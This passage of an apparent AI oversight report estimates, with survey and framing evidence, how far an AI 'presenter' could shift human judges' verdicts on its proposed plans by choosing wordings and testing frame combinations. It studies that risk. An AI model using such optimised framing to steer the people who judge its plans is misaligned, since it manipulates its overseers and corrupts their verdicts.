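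However, most of the reasons for the factor do not apply to judges. A voter may leave the room during an advertisement, forget it within days, or see the opponent's advertisements before election day. A judge has to read the question to answer it and usually answers straight away, so in that respect she is much more like someone taking a Swayable survey than someone watching television at home.

The judge may still be harder to sway than a survey participant, who loses nothing by answering carelessly. She may feel responsible for the result, read the question several times or discuss it with others. If she takes a week to decide, some of the effect of the wording may fade. Survey values of σ are therefore a sensible starting point. They may be somewhat too high, but nothing about the judge's situation justifies dividing them by 100.

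Even for elections, the factor comes from average effects. Applying it to σ assumes that the spread shrinks in the same proportion as the average, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of that assumption. The assumption would fail if the effects of some advertisements lasted longer than those of others, because the best advertisement in a survey might then not be the best on election day. A presenter whose judges answer immediately does not have this problem.

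### Three hundred and thirty-six arguments

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, studied 12 British policy issues that were in dispute but not at the top of the news, such as a sugar tax, fracking and the closing of large shops on Boxing Day. For each issue they prepared one argument for and one against in each of 14 rhetorical types, including appeals to expertise, metaphors, moral claims and attacks on opponents' motives. They adapted most of the 336 arguments from speeches in Parliament.

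In the first experiment, 3,317 people saw pairs of arguments about the same issue and picked the more persuasive one. Each argument appeared in only about 79 comparisons, too few to judge it reliably on its own. A model therefore estimated the average strength of each type of argument and how much individual arguments varied around that average. This separates true variation from noise, much as the meta-analysis above does.

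Appeals to authority did best on average, and metaphors and personal attacks did worst. But arguments of the same type differed from each other much more than the type averages did. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for a sugar tax and for nationalising the railways, and among the weakest for surveillance powers and for closing shops on Boxing Day. To get most of the available gain, a presenter would therefore have to find out what works for the question at hand, rather than which type of rhetoric works in general.

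People are poor judges of what persuades them, so a second experiment measured changes of opinion. For each issue, participants read a paragraph on each side and then said whether they supported the policy, giving 13,200 responses in all. One group read the strongest arguments in favour and the weakest against, and the other read the reverse. Support differed between the two groups by about 7 points on average, and by as much as 19 points for the sugar tax.

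A rough calculation converts this into a σ. If argument strengths are normally distributed, the best three of 14 average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst three average the same distance below it. Moving from one condition to the other changes the average strength of the arguments by about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, or about 5 in total. A 7-point effect implies a σ of 1.4 points, and the 19-point effect for the sugar tax implies 3.7. The average σ of 1.4 is probably an underestimate, because Blumenau and Lauderdale picked the arguments using noisy estimates and will not always have found the best and worst. The sugar tax figure may be too high, since it is the largest of 12. The conversion also assumes that a paragraph is as strong as the average of its arguments, which the experiment did not test.

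Different groups of people mostly agreed about which arguments were strong. The correlation in argument strength was 0.94 between people with and without degrees and 0.88 between men and women, but only 0.46 between Conservative and Labour voters. Averaging over two groups that disagree hides part of the variation within each, which matters if all the judges come from one group. With two equally large groups and a correlation of 0.46, σ within either group is about 17% larger than σ for everyone together.

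### Classic changes of wording and order

Psychologists and pollsters have found much larger effects by changing a few words. In the disease problem, the sure option saves 200 of 600 people and the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that about 75% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and about 75% chose the gamble when they were described as lives lost. The share choosing the sure option therefore differed by about 50 points.

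The effect is real, but the original gap was unusually large. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples with about 6,000 participants and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. That is a gap of 25 to 30 percentage points when answers are near 50%.

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, regularly asks some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". The share who say "too little" is about 40 percentage points higher with the second wording. The two phrases do not mean exactly the same thing, so the two groups may have different programmes in mind. The wording may therefore change the option being judged as well as its presentation.

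Donald Rugg tested a closer pair of wordings around 1940, when he asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. About 54% said the government should forbid them, but about 75% said it should not allow them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, so the 21-point gap comes from the verb.

Order can matter as much as wording. In the 1950 survey about communist journalists that Armstrong recalls, moving one question ahead of another changed agreement by 37 percentage points. The order of the answer choices within a single question usually matters less. In experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found differences of about ten points on some questions and none on others.

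Some states vary the order of candidates on the ballot by lottery or rotation, so real elections can show how order affects votes. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied California elections from 1978 to 2002. In nonpartisan races, being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about 3 percentage points. In general elections, they found no clear benefit for major-party candidates, whose supporters can look for the party label.

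Comparing these results with the rest requires converting gaps into spreads. If half the pool uses each version, the spread σ is half the gap, as with the 3-point frame.

| Change | Gap (points) | σ if each version is half the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, original | 50 | 25 |
| Disease problem, Many Labs | 25 to 30 | 12 to 15 |
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | about 40 | about 20 |
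| Order of the 1950 questions on journalists | 37 | 18 |
| "Not allow" or "forbid" | about 21 | about 10 |
| Order of answers, where it matters | about 10 | about 5 |
| First on the ballot, nonpartisan race | about 3 | about 1.5 |
| First on the ballot, major party, general election | near 0 | near 0 |

The spread is smaller if the two versions are not equally common. If one version makes up a fraction q of the pool, the gap contributes a σ of √(q(1−q)) times its size. If only one wording in ten said "welfare", the 40-point gap would contribute a σ of 12 points instead of 20. The presenter could still use the full gap, but would have to find the rare version first.

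A more serious problem is that these examples are famous because their effects are large. Survey researchers have compared wordings for over eighty years, and textbooks repeat the most striking results, so the examples have already been selected for large gaps. Suppose the 40-point gap were the largest among 500 pairs of wordings, with both wordings in each pair drawn at random from a pool with the same standard deviation, σ. The gap between two draws has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the largest of 500 such gaps, in either direction, would be about 3.2 times that. σ would then be about 9 points, less than half of the 20 in the table. Real questions do not all have the same σ, so this calculation only indicates how much the choice of examples can matter.

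### Meta-analyses and publication bias

Averaging over many experiments avoids relying on famous examples. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on framing and moral judgement, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw each version, the average effect was half a standard deviation. On a yes/no question near 50%, that is a gap of 20 to 25 percentage points, which would give a σ of 10 to 12 points for a pool of two versions. But they found evidence of publication bias, and the effect shrinks when they correct for it.

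Publication bias can make small framing effects look large. Suppose the true gap between two versions is 3 points and an experiment shows each version to 200 people, which gives a standard error of 5 points. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured gap is at least 9.8 points. About 9% of experiments will reach that in the right direction, and their average gap will be 12 points. If journals published only those experiments, readers would see a consistent effect of about 12 points and estimate σ at 6 instead of 1.5. A presenter that uses small trials to pick wordings will tend to overestimate the effects of the ones it picks for the same reason, known as the winner's curse.

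Coppock and colleagues point out that keeping only the significant effects on candidates' favourability would have left four of their 59 results: one large negative effect in May, and one large positive and two negative effects in October. Theorists could then have proposed explanations based on those particular advertisements or weeks, even though sampling error was enough to account for the differences.

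Older meta-analyses provide little protection against publication bias. *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research* (2011), a review of research on judgement and decision making, concludes that most meta-analyses in the field tested for this bias inadequately or not at all. Its authors suspect that the bias is common. Statistical corrections help, but they rest on assumptions about which results are missing. A complete archive like Swayable's needs no such correction, which is a good reason to give its small estimates more weight than the larger ones from journals.

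The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small when people heard competing frames. A verdict lies somewhere between an attitude and a behaviour, since the judge only gives an answer, but that answer decides something.

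Several meta-analyses that Kühberger cites find that framing a message's goal in terms of gains or losses has almost no effect on average. *The Advantages of Compliance or the Disadvantages of Noncompliance?* covers 165 effect sizes and 50,780 participants. It finds no general advantage for messages about losses, but messages about gains did better for preventing disease. A presenter who knew which version suited the question could therefore still shift verdicts with a frame that makes no difference on average.

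### A plausible range for σ

No single value of σ fits all this evidence, mainly because people's existing opinions differ in strength. Where opinions are strong, presentation has little effect. *Framing Effects* describes an experiment by Bechtel and colleagues (2015) during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, in which voters responded to frames by moving closer to their own party's position, whichever side the frame favored. Kühberger also cites evidence that describing a product by its good or bad side matters less, or not at all, once people have tried it. At the other extreme, most participants in the disease problem have never considered the choice before and will never learn what happened to the 600 people.

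The following ranges are judgements, and they apply to people who answer soon after reading the question.

| Kind of question | Plausible σ (points) | Expected gain from the best of 100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled political choices | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Policies and candidates on which many people have loose views | 1 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Unfamiliar or hypothetical choices | 5 to 15 | 13 to 38 |

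The first row comes from the 2020 advertisements, and its gains are too small to matter except in a close vote. The second row covers the 2018 advertisements and the British arguments, whose estimates of 1.4 points are close to the 1.5 points for the 3-point frame. The lower limit is 1 because both estimates include more than the effect of presentation.

The third row is much less certain. The Many Labs result supports a σ of 12 to 15 for one well-known frame, and a presenter with a comparable frame for its own question could gain that much. For an ordinary, unfamiliar question, a σ of 5 to 10 is more likely, after allowing for publication bias and researchers' choice of striking examples. At the top of the range, the gains are also too large to simply add to a percentage, and the normal curve estimates them poorly.

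An AI that proposes new plans will often ask its judges about things they have never thought about, and those questions belong in the third row. The estimates in that row come mostly from pairs of wordings that researchers expected to get different answers, so we can learn little from them about how much answers would vary across a thousand wordings of one such question.

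## Combining wording, order and emphasis

Someone presenting a plan can describe its benefits before or after its drawbacks, call a payment a fee or a charge, and stress either safety or speed. Each feature that the presenter can vary separately is called a *dimension*. K dimensions with m versions each give m^K complete presentations, so three dimensions with ten versions each give a thousand.

The combined shift is easiest to calculate when effects are *additive*, meaning that each feature shifts the verdict by the same amount whatever the other features are. The presenter can then use the best version of every feature, and the combined shift is the sum of the individual shifts.

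### Why the best combination grows faster than the spread

Suppose the shift from a whole presentation is the sum of K separate shifts, one per dimension, each measured from the average for its own dimension. Suppose too that the pool contains every combination equally often, and that each dimension on its own has a spread of s points. The variances of independent quantities add, so the spread of the whole pool is

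σ = √K·s.

If the best version of each of K features lies b points above that feature's average, the best presentation lies K·b points above the overall average. Quadrupling the number of features quadruples this gap but only doubles the spread among presentations. In a randomly chosen presentation, most of the favourable versions cancel against unfavourable ones, but a presenter that picks the best version of every feature avoids this.

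This may seem to conflict with the ceiling σ√(2 ln N), which grows so slowly with the number of candidates. But the number of candidates is now m^K, and its logarithm is K·ln m. Substituting both expressions gives

σ√(2 ln N) = √K·s × √(2K ln m) = K·s·√(2 ln m).

One √K comes from the spread and the other from the number of presentations, so the ceiling also grows in proportion to K.

When each feature has two equally common versions, the better version is exactly s above average, so the best combination of K features gains K·s. The ceiling is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 times that. The gain therefore stays 15% below the ceiling however many features the presenter adds, whereas the gain from independent normal draws approaches the ceiling as the number of draws grows.

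### Twenty 3-point frames

Take twenty features, each of which is a 3-point frame: two versions, 1.5 points either side of the average. They make 2^20, or 1,048,576, presentations. The total spread is 1.5 × √20, or 6.7 points, and the best combination is 20 × 1.5, or 30 points, above average. If the average verdict is 50% yes, the presenter can get anything from 20% to 80% by choosing among features that each look negligible. (Effects this large cannot keep adding up near the ends of a percentage scale.)

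The ceiling formula gives 35 points for this pool, which is correct as an upper limit but impossible as an estimate, since no combination exceeds 30. The exact e(N) for a million independent normal draws is slightly closer, at 32.7 points, but still impossible. Counting the presentations shows where the bell curve is inaccurate. Changing one feature moves the verdict by 3 points, so the possible shifts run from −30 to 30 in steps of 3.

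| Shift of at least (points) | Presentations that reach it | Number the bell curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 137,980 | about 138,000 |
| 18 | 6,196 | about 7,300 |
| 24 | 211 | about 420 |
| 27 | 21 | about 75 |
| 30 | 1 | about 11 |
| 33 | 0 | about 1 |

The bell curve is nearly exact for moderately good presentations but eleven times too high for the best one. The curve extends without limit, but a presentation needs more favourable features to move further above the average, and it can go no higher once all of them are favourable.

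The best of a million unstructured candidates with a spread of 1.5 points gains only 7.3 points, less than a quarter as much as the best combination of the twenty features. The two pools are almost the same size, so the difference comes from the spread, which is 6.7 points for the combinations. If the twenty features had a total spread of 1.5 points, each would have a gap of only 0.67 points, and the best combination would gain 6.7 points, slightly less than the best of the unstructured million.

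Splitting a text into more features raises the best result only if each new feature adds variation of its own. If the effect of each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, choosing the best of a million presentations gains 7.3 points when they are versions of a single feature, 11.3 when they combine three features with a hundred versions each, and 13.8 when they combine six features with ten versions each.

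Additivity also makes the best presentation much easier to find. If the presenter can measure or predict each feature's effect, they need only twenty comparisons, one per feature, instead of comparing a million texts.

### When every combination has its own effect

At the opposite extreme, the effect of a feature depends completely on the rest of the text. Moving the costs to the end might help when the text says "fee" and hurt when it says "charge", and both results would change with every other choice. Each of the million presentations then has its own effect, unrelated to the effects of presentations that differ from it by only one choice.

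Physicists call this case the *random energy model*, which Bernard Derrida introduced in the 1980s to study disordered magnets. *Derrida's random energy models* (Kistler, 2014) defines it as 2^K independent normal draws, each with variance K, the same variance as a sum of K features with variance 1 each. For large K, the maximum is close to the usual ceiling, which here is K√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18 per feature.

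With twenty features and a total spread of 6.7 points, the exact expected maximum is 32.7 points if the effects interact completely (the limiting formula gives 35) and the maximum is 30 if they add. The presenter's best possible result is therefore about the same in both cases.

Results for cases between the two extremes come from evolutionary biology. In the *NK model*, which Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed in the late 1980s, an organism has N genes, and its fitness is the sum of one contribution from each. Each contribution depends on that gene and K others. (N and K have different meanings in the rest of this report.) The model also describes a text if its features take the place of genes and the verdict takes the place of fitness. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) proves that the maximum approaches 1.18 per gene as the number of genes grows, provided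 each gene interacts with a fixed fraction of the others. This limit is the same whether the fraction is a tenth or all of them.

Without interactions, the same model gives a smaller gain. There are then only two normal draws to choose from for each gene, and the better of the two averages 0.56, so twenty such features would add 17 points instead of 30.

Interactions between features affect the search for the best text much more than they affect the maximum shift. Suppose a presenter starts from a random text and changes one feature at a time, keeping each change that helps. If the effects add, each change kept brings the text closer to the single best one. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) notes that this takes, on average, half as many steps as there are features, since about half of them already have the right version. For twenty features,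 that is ten steps.

If every combination has its own effect, a presenter who changes one feature at a time soon gets stuck on a local peak, a text that no single change can improve. The same work gives the chance that a random text is a local peak as 1 in 21 for twenty features, so there are about 50,000 peaks. A peak has a larger effect than the twenty texts that differ from it by one feature, so its effect is distributed like the best of 21 independent draws, and a typical peak is only about 13 points above average. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that the search ends early because each successful change roughly halves the number of better texts. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and the search often ends on a low peak.

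Trying bigger changes does not help much either, because the effects of the texts already tested cannot be used to predict the effects of the rest. To be sure of finding the best text, the presenter would have to test all million. Chen and Tang's results suggest that gradually improving a good text is also difficult when interaction is partial. They prove that there are exponentially many nearly optimal combinations that differ from one another in about half of their genes. Moving from one such combination to another while staying close to the maximum fitness requires changing a large share of the genes in a single step.

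### How frames interfere with each other

Real texts presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. The simplest way to describe an interaction is to take two 3-point frames and write x and y for their versions, with +1 for the favourable version and −1 for the other. The shift is then

1.5x + 1.5y + c·xy,

where c measures the interaction. If c is zero, using both favourable versions gains 3 points. If c is −1, both together gain 2 points and either one alone gains 1, so it is still best to use both. If c is −2, both together gain 1 point and either one alone gains 2. The presenter can choose each feature separately and still find the best pair as long as the interaction is smaller than 1.5 in size.

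But with twenty features there are 190 pairs, and very weak interactions can add up. Suppose c is −0.1 for every pair. Switching one feature to its favourable version then reduces the gap of every other feature by 0.4 points. Each feature's gap, averaged over all presentations, is still 3 points. However, a text with all twenty favourable versions gains 11 points instead of 30, and the best text, with 17 or 18 of them, gains about 12.

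An experiment on a single pair of frames is unlikely to detect an interaction as small as 0.4 points. For an interaction of that size to be twice the standard error, each of the four combinations would need about 250,000 people. So a long list of experiments with no significant interaction between any pair of frames does not show that the effects of twenty frames can be added together.

If the interactions vary in sign, the presenter may lose or gain. If they average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their combined contribution across 190 pairs has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, as large as that of the twenty main effects. The text that uses all twenty individual winners would then gain about 16 to 44 points, and it would often not be the best available.

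Interactions between frames are probably mostly negative, because several features may bring the same consideration to mind, and a second reminder of safety has little effect on a judge who is already thinking about it. For example, the twenty features might form five groups of four, where each group is about one consideration that favours yes and a single mention produces the full 3 points. A random text mentions nearly all five considerations, so a presenter that wants a yes can gain only about 1 point over the average, while one that wants a no can remove every mention and move the verdict 14 points the other way. The reachable range is then 15 points instead of 60.

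Repeating a frame seems to add little to its effect. In an experiment on opinion about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* found that framing effects depended more on the quality of the frames than on how often people heard them.

People also notice a smaller share of a text's features when it has more of them. A researcher who tests one change in a two-sentence question can expect most people to notice it. If a longer text contains twenty such features and each judge notices five at random, the average gap per feature falls from 3 points to 0.75, and the best combination gains 7.5 points.

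Other features contradict each other. Describing a plan as a small, safe adjustment could win support, and so could emphasising how much it will improve people's lives, but a judge who reads both descriptions in one text may trust neither. A text in which every choice favours the same answer can also look like an advertisement, and judges who notice this may discount all of it or react against it. This suspicion depends on many features at once, so experiments that combine only two or three would probably miss it.

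Some changes reinforce each other instead. Putting the costs last may matter more if the opening is vivid enough to make readers stop there. But reinforcement would have to be common to offset repetition and limited attention, which affect almost any long text.

### Experiments on combined frames

A factorial experiment directly tests whether the effects of two or more features add up, by showing each combination of features to a different group. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked internet users whether they were willing to hear about more health surveys. They varied the wording ("Notify me" or "Do NOT notify me") and the default, the answer recorded if the person did nothing. Changing the default leaves the two options unchanged, though it is not quite a change of wording, order or emphasis. The first experiment used a single tick-box, and the second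 used separate buttons for yes and no. The table shows the percentage who agreed to be contacted.

| Wording and default | Tick box | Yes and no buttons |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me", default is no contact | 48.2 | 59.9 |
| "Notify me", default is contact | 73.8 | 89.2 |
| "Do NOT notify me", default is no contact | 69.2 | 44.2 |
| "Do NOT notify me", default is contact | 96.3 | 76.9 |

Wording and default are minor features of a question, but changing both raises agreement by more than 40 points in each experiment, which nearly equals the sum of their separate effects. With the tick box, starting from the lowest figure, changing the wording alone adds 21 points and changing the default alone adds 26. Changing both adds 48, compared with a sum of 47. With the buttons, the separate changes add 16 and 33 points, and changing both adds 45, compared with a sum of 48.

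Johnson and colleagues found no significant interaction in the second experiment and a marginal one in the first (p < 0.08). The percentages add almost exactly, but the test used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a yes. On that scale, additive effects would have produced about 87% in the last row of the tick-box column instead of 96%. Whether two effects interact can therefore depend on the scale used to add them.

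The experiments were also too small to establish additivity, since they could easily have missed an interaction large enough to matter. The first had 277 participants, roughly 70 per group, and the second had 235, roughly 40 per group. The standard error of the interaction, measured as the difference between the two wording effects, was about 10 points in the first experiment and 14 in the second.

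Comparing the two columns gives a stronger reason for caution. "Do NOT notify me" raised agreement by more than 20 points with the tick box and lowered it by 12 to 16 points with the buttons. The answer format apparently reversed the effect of the wording, perhaps because saying no to a request not to be notified involves a double negative. The participants came from the same panel but were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the reversal is real, a presenter that learned the best wording in one format and used it in the other would have picked the worse wording.

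Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans. In the original data, the effects of wording and default seemed to add together, and the default effect was the larger. In the repeat, the positive wording again raised agreement, but they found no evidence of a default effect. They did find one in a different scenario, where participants decided whether to register as organ donors. They found none when they asked part of the sample about receiving more information on organ donation, varying wording and default in the same way. They conclude that default effects depend on framing and context.

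A much larger test comes from Amazon. Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, optimised a message that offered customers a service. The message had a title, an image, a list of bullet points and two buttons or links for accepting and declining. The image had three versions and everything else had two, which makes 48 messages. Three algorithms ran side by side for twelve days, each with tens of thousands of views a day:

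- One chose each component separately and settled on a message within three days.
- One also modelled interactions between pairs of components, and took nine days to settle on the same message.
- One treated the 48 messages as unrelated, as in the random energy model, and had hardly begun to settle when the experiment ended.

The winning message had a purchase rate 21% higher, in relative terms, than the median message and 44% higher than the worst. Neither pairwise nor three-way interactions were statistically significant. When Hill and colleagues simulated a search on the fitted model, changing one component at a time reached the best message in 94% of attempts without restarting. On artificial data with strong interactions, the same method succeeded in 35%.

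A follow-up on mobile phones, with 32 messages, did find significant pairwise interactions, but no three-way ones. The components were similar, so results did not carry over completely between settings even for the same kind of message. Buying a service also differs from giving a verdict, and an image can add content as well as emphasis. The experiment is still good evidence that people who choose each of five components separately can find a combination that works well. It provides little evidence about twenty components, which form 190 pairs instead of 10.

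Conjoint experiments randomly vary many features of the same description or text, so they could in principle measure interactions among all of them. In practice, researchers usually report each feature's effect averaged over all the versions of the others. Blumenau and Lauderdale describe one such experiment by Grimmer and Fong, which measures an "average marginal component effect" for each feature of a text. In the example with weak negative interactions, this method would correctly find twenty effects of 3 points. Adding them up would then predict a gain of 30 points, but the best text gains only 12.

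Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment on British policy arguments cannot show how rhetorical elements work in combination, because they wrote each argument to contain only one. They consider interactions between elements possible and in some cases likely.

### How many large effects can exist at once

Even without experiments on combinations, mathematics limits how many large independent effects a single outcome can have. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021), in *The piranha problem*, compare such effects to piranhas, because someone who puts many of them in one tank will soon have fewer. Their simplest result concerns p independent factors that all have a correlation of at least τ, in size, with the same outcome. It must then be true that

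τ ≤ 1/√p.

Each independent factor accounts for a share of the outcome's variance equal to the square of its correlation with the outcome, and these shares cannot sum to more than 1. If the factors are correlated with each other, the limit on the sum of squared correlations rises from 1 to the largest eigenvalue of the factors' correlation matrix. Tosh and colleagues say the theorems are not new, but they use them in a new way, to check whether a whole collection of published findings can be true together.

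They illustrate the problem with a 1996 experiment in which students who had read words associated with old age walked 13% more slowly. The result failed to replicate, but if it were true, a hundred other trivial influences might have effects of the same size. Independent effects add on a logarithmic scale, so their total would have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 × ln 1.13, or 0.61. People's walking speed would regularly rise or fall by a factor of 1.8 for no reason they could notice.

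People do not walk like that, and Tosh and colleagues list four possible explanations. The influences may interfere with each other, each may be much smaller than 13%, there may be far fewer of them, or a few may be large and the rest tiny. Each of these would reduce what a presenter can gain from combining frames. For instance, if one of twenty features has a gap of 10 points and the others have gaps of 1 point, the total spread is 5.5 points and the best combination gains 14.5 points. Twenty equal features with the same total spread would gain 24 points.

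The twenty 3-point frames are well within the theorem's limit. When the average verdict is 50%, one person's answer, counted as 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 50 points. The effect of a 3-point frame has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its correlation with the answer is 1.5/50, or 0.03. The limit for twenty frames is 1/√20, or 0.22. Each frame explains 0.09% of the variance in individual answers, and all twenty together explain 1.8%. The theorem alone would allow more than 1,100 such frames, although their effects could not all add up on a scale from 0 to 100%.

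Tosh and colleagues discuss a more extreme case that also has twenty causes, each of which shifts the log-odds of a yes by 0.5. Aligning all twenty shifts the log-odds by 10, which moves the probability from about 1% to 99%. They consider this unrealistic in fields such as voting and marketing, where nobody can predict individuals that well. A frame that moves a probability near 50% by 3 points shifts the log-odds by only 0.12, so twenty of them shift it by 2.4 and leave nearly all the differences between individuals unexplained.

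The theorem is more restrictive when the outcome is the verdict of a whole group, because individual differences average out and leave only the spread between presentations. The variances of the separate frames cannot sum to more than σ², whether or not the frames interact. If σ is 1.5 points, a single 3-point frame with equally common versions reaches that limit. If σ is 4 points, seven such frames fit within the limit, and their best combination gains 10.5 points. Twenty such frames require a σ of at least 6.7 points.

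The example therefore overstates how far a presenter could shift verdicts on most political questions, for which σ is probably 4 points at most. A σ of 6.7 is plausible only for unfamiliar or hypothetical questions. It would mean that two randomly chosen presentations of the same question typically produce verdicts 7 or 8 points apart, which researchers could check with a moderately large survey.

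But the limit applies only to the pool a researcher has tested. Suppose the favourable version of each of the twenty features appears in one text in twenty. Each feature then contributes 0.65 points to the spread instead of 1.5, and the total spread is 2.9 points. If the effects add, the distance between the least and the most favourable presentation is still 60 points. A survey of ordinary drafts would almost never include a text with more than four or five of the favourable versions, but a presenter that had identified them one at a time could use all twenty.

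## Choosing by imperfect predictions of the effect

A presenter rarely knows how each candidate presentation will affect the verdict. It predicts the effects, perhaps using a trial audience, a language model or experience, and chooses the candidate with the highest predicted effect. Its gain then depends on the prediction accuracy ρ, the correlation between predicted and true effects across the candidates.

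Suppose predicted and true effects are jointly normal. Subtract the average from each prediction, divide by the standard deviation, and call the result Z(i). The true effect then splits into two parts,

X(i) = ρσ·Z(i) + σ√(1−ρ²)·W(i),

where W(i) is a standard normal draw unrelated to any prediction. The presenter picks the candidate with the largest Z, which averages e(N). It cannot see W, so the W of the candidate it picks averages zero. The expected true gain is therefore

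ρσe(N).

With a thousand candidates, σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the presenter gains 2.4 points, compared with 4.9 if it knew every effect exactly. With exact knowledge, it would need only twelve candidates to gain 2.4 points. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds as much to the gain as increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to nearly twelve thousand.

Luck matters more than it does under perfect selection, because the part of the chosen presentation's effect that the predictions miss can take any value. In this example, that part has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the chosen presentation does worse than an average one about one time in thirty.

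### The winner's curse

Suppose the predictions are results from a trial whose sampling error has standard deviation s. The measured results then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), and

ρ = σ/√(σ² + s²).

On average, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is √(σ² + s²)·e(N), but its true lead is ρσ·e(N), which is ρ² times the measured lead. If ρ is 0.5, three quarters of the measured lead is sampling error.

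Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem for any decision that ranks options by estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option disappoints on average, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. When the true values are one standard error apart, the disappointment is 0.54, which a 2007 correction revised from 0.22. When they are three standard errors apart, it is 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

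The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. Given a measured lead of y points, the expected true lead is

y × σ²/(σ² + s²),

which is ρ²y. This holds for the winner as well as for everyone else, since the presenter chose the winner using only the measurements that the formula already takes into account. The presenter does have to know σ, which it can estimate from the whole set of candidates with a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls that a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used this approach.

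If every candidate has the same number of respondents, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. If the samples are unequal, it can change which candidate ranks first. For example, with σ = 1.5, a wording with a measured lead of 5 points and a standard error of 5 has a shrunken lead of 0.4 points, while a wording with a measured lead of 3 points and a standard error of 1 has a shrunken lead of 2.1 points. The presenter should use the second.

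### Spending a test budget

If about 50% of answers are yes, a test with 1,000 respondents per candidate has a sampling error of 50/√1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. For the 2018 advertisements, where σ is 1.4 points after the published correction, ρ is then 0.66. For the lower-level races of 2020, where σ is 0.5 points, ρ is only 0.30.

Testing a hundred candidates this way takes 100,000 people. When σ is 1.4, the winner appears to lead the average by 5.3 points but really leads by 2.3. When σ is 0.5, it appears to lead by 4.2 points but really leads by 0.4. The two trials would look similar to anyone who saw only the winners' apparent leads.

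A presenter with a fixed number of respondents has to choose between testing more candidates and testing each one better. With T respondents divided equally among N candidates, the error variance is 2,500N/T, and the expected gain is

σ²e(N)/√(σ² + 2,500N/T).

The numerator grows very slowly with N, while the denominator eventually grows like the square root of N. The table gives the gain in points for σ = 1.5.

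| Candidates N | 10,000 respondents in total | 100,000 respondents in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With 10,000 respondents, the best plan is to test about twelve candidates on 800 people each, and with 100,000 it is to test about fifty on 2,000 each. This tenfold increase gains the presenter only about one more point. Presenters can learn more from the same number of respondents by testing in rounds and dropping the weakest candidates early, or by asking people for their opinion beforehand. If those earlier answers explain three quarters of the variation between people, 1,000 respondents are as informative as 4,000 would be without them.

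Even small gains can justify the cost of experiments when the presenter will show the winner to millions of people. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, campaigns did best by spending more than 10% of their media budget on experiments. The researchers also looked for a cheaper way to choose, by coding each advertisement for features that academics and consultants think persuasive, such as its tone, its messenger and its use of facts. They found at best limited support for any of these theories, and features that predicted larger effects in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. So a presenter that relies on general rules of persuasion may have a ρ close to zero.

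### Testing twenty frames at once

The budgets above treat every presentation as unrelated to the others. If effects are additive, the same number of respondents goes much further.

If 1,000 respondents each see a random combination of the twenty 3-point frames, about 500 see each version of any given feature, whatever else is in their text. The measured difference between the two halves has a standard error of √(0.5/500), or 3.2 points, and the true difference is 3 points. The better version therefore scores higher in the sample with probability Φ(3/3.16), about 83%.

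The presenter now uses whichever version of each feature did better. A right choice gains 1.5 points over the average and a wrong one loses 1.5, so the expected gain is

20 × 1.5 × (0.83 − 0.17) ≈ 20 points,

out of a possible 30. This comes from a trial too small to show that any particular frame has an effect. A typical feature falls short of statistical significance, but the presenter only needs to be right more often than wrong.

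Separate tests would be far less efficient. If the presenter splits the 1,000 people into twenty groups of 50 and tests one feature on each group, it picks the better version of each feature only 58% of the time and gains 5 points. If it tests whole presentations and ignores their structure, it does best by trying about twenty of them on 50 people each, which gains 8.6 points. In the factorial experiment, every respondent provides evidence about all twenty features, and the presenter can use the results to rank a million presentations even though people have seen at most a thousand of them.

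The gap shrinks quickly with more respondents. With 4,000, the expected gain is 28 points, and with 10,000, the presenter has a 97% chance of getting all twenty features right. The winner's curse still applies, so in the trial with 1,000 people, the estimated effects of the chosen versions add up to about 36 points on average, more than the best combination can produce.

The weak negative interaction of −0.1 for every pair lowers the largest gain that any text can achieve. The trial with 1,000 people then leads to a gain of 11 or 12 points instead of 20. This is already close to the maximum, so a larger trial would add little.

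### Simulated respondents

Asking a language model to play the respondents costs almost nothing per answer, so a presenter could use it on millions of presentations.

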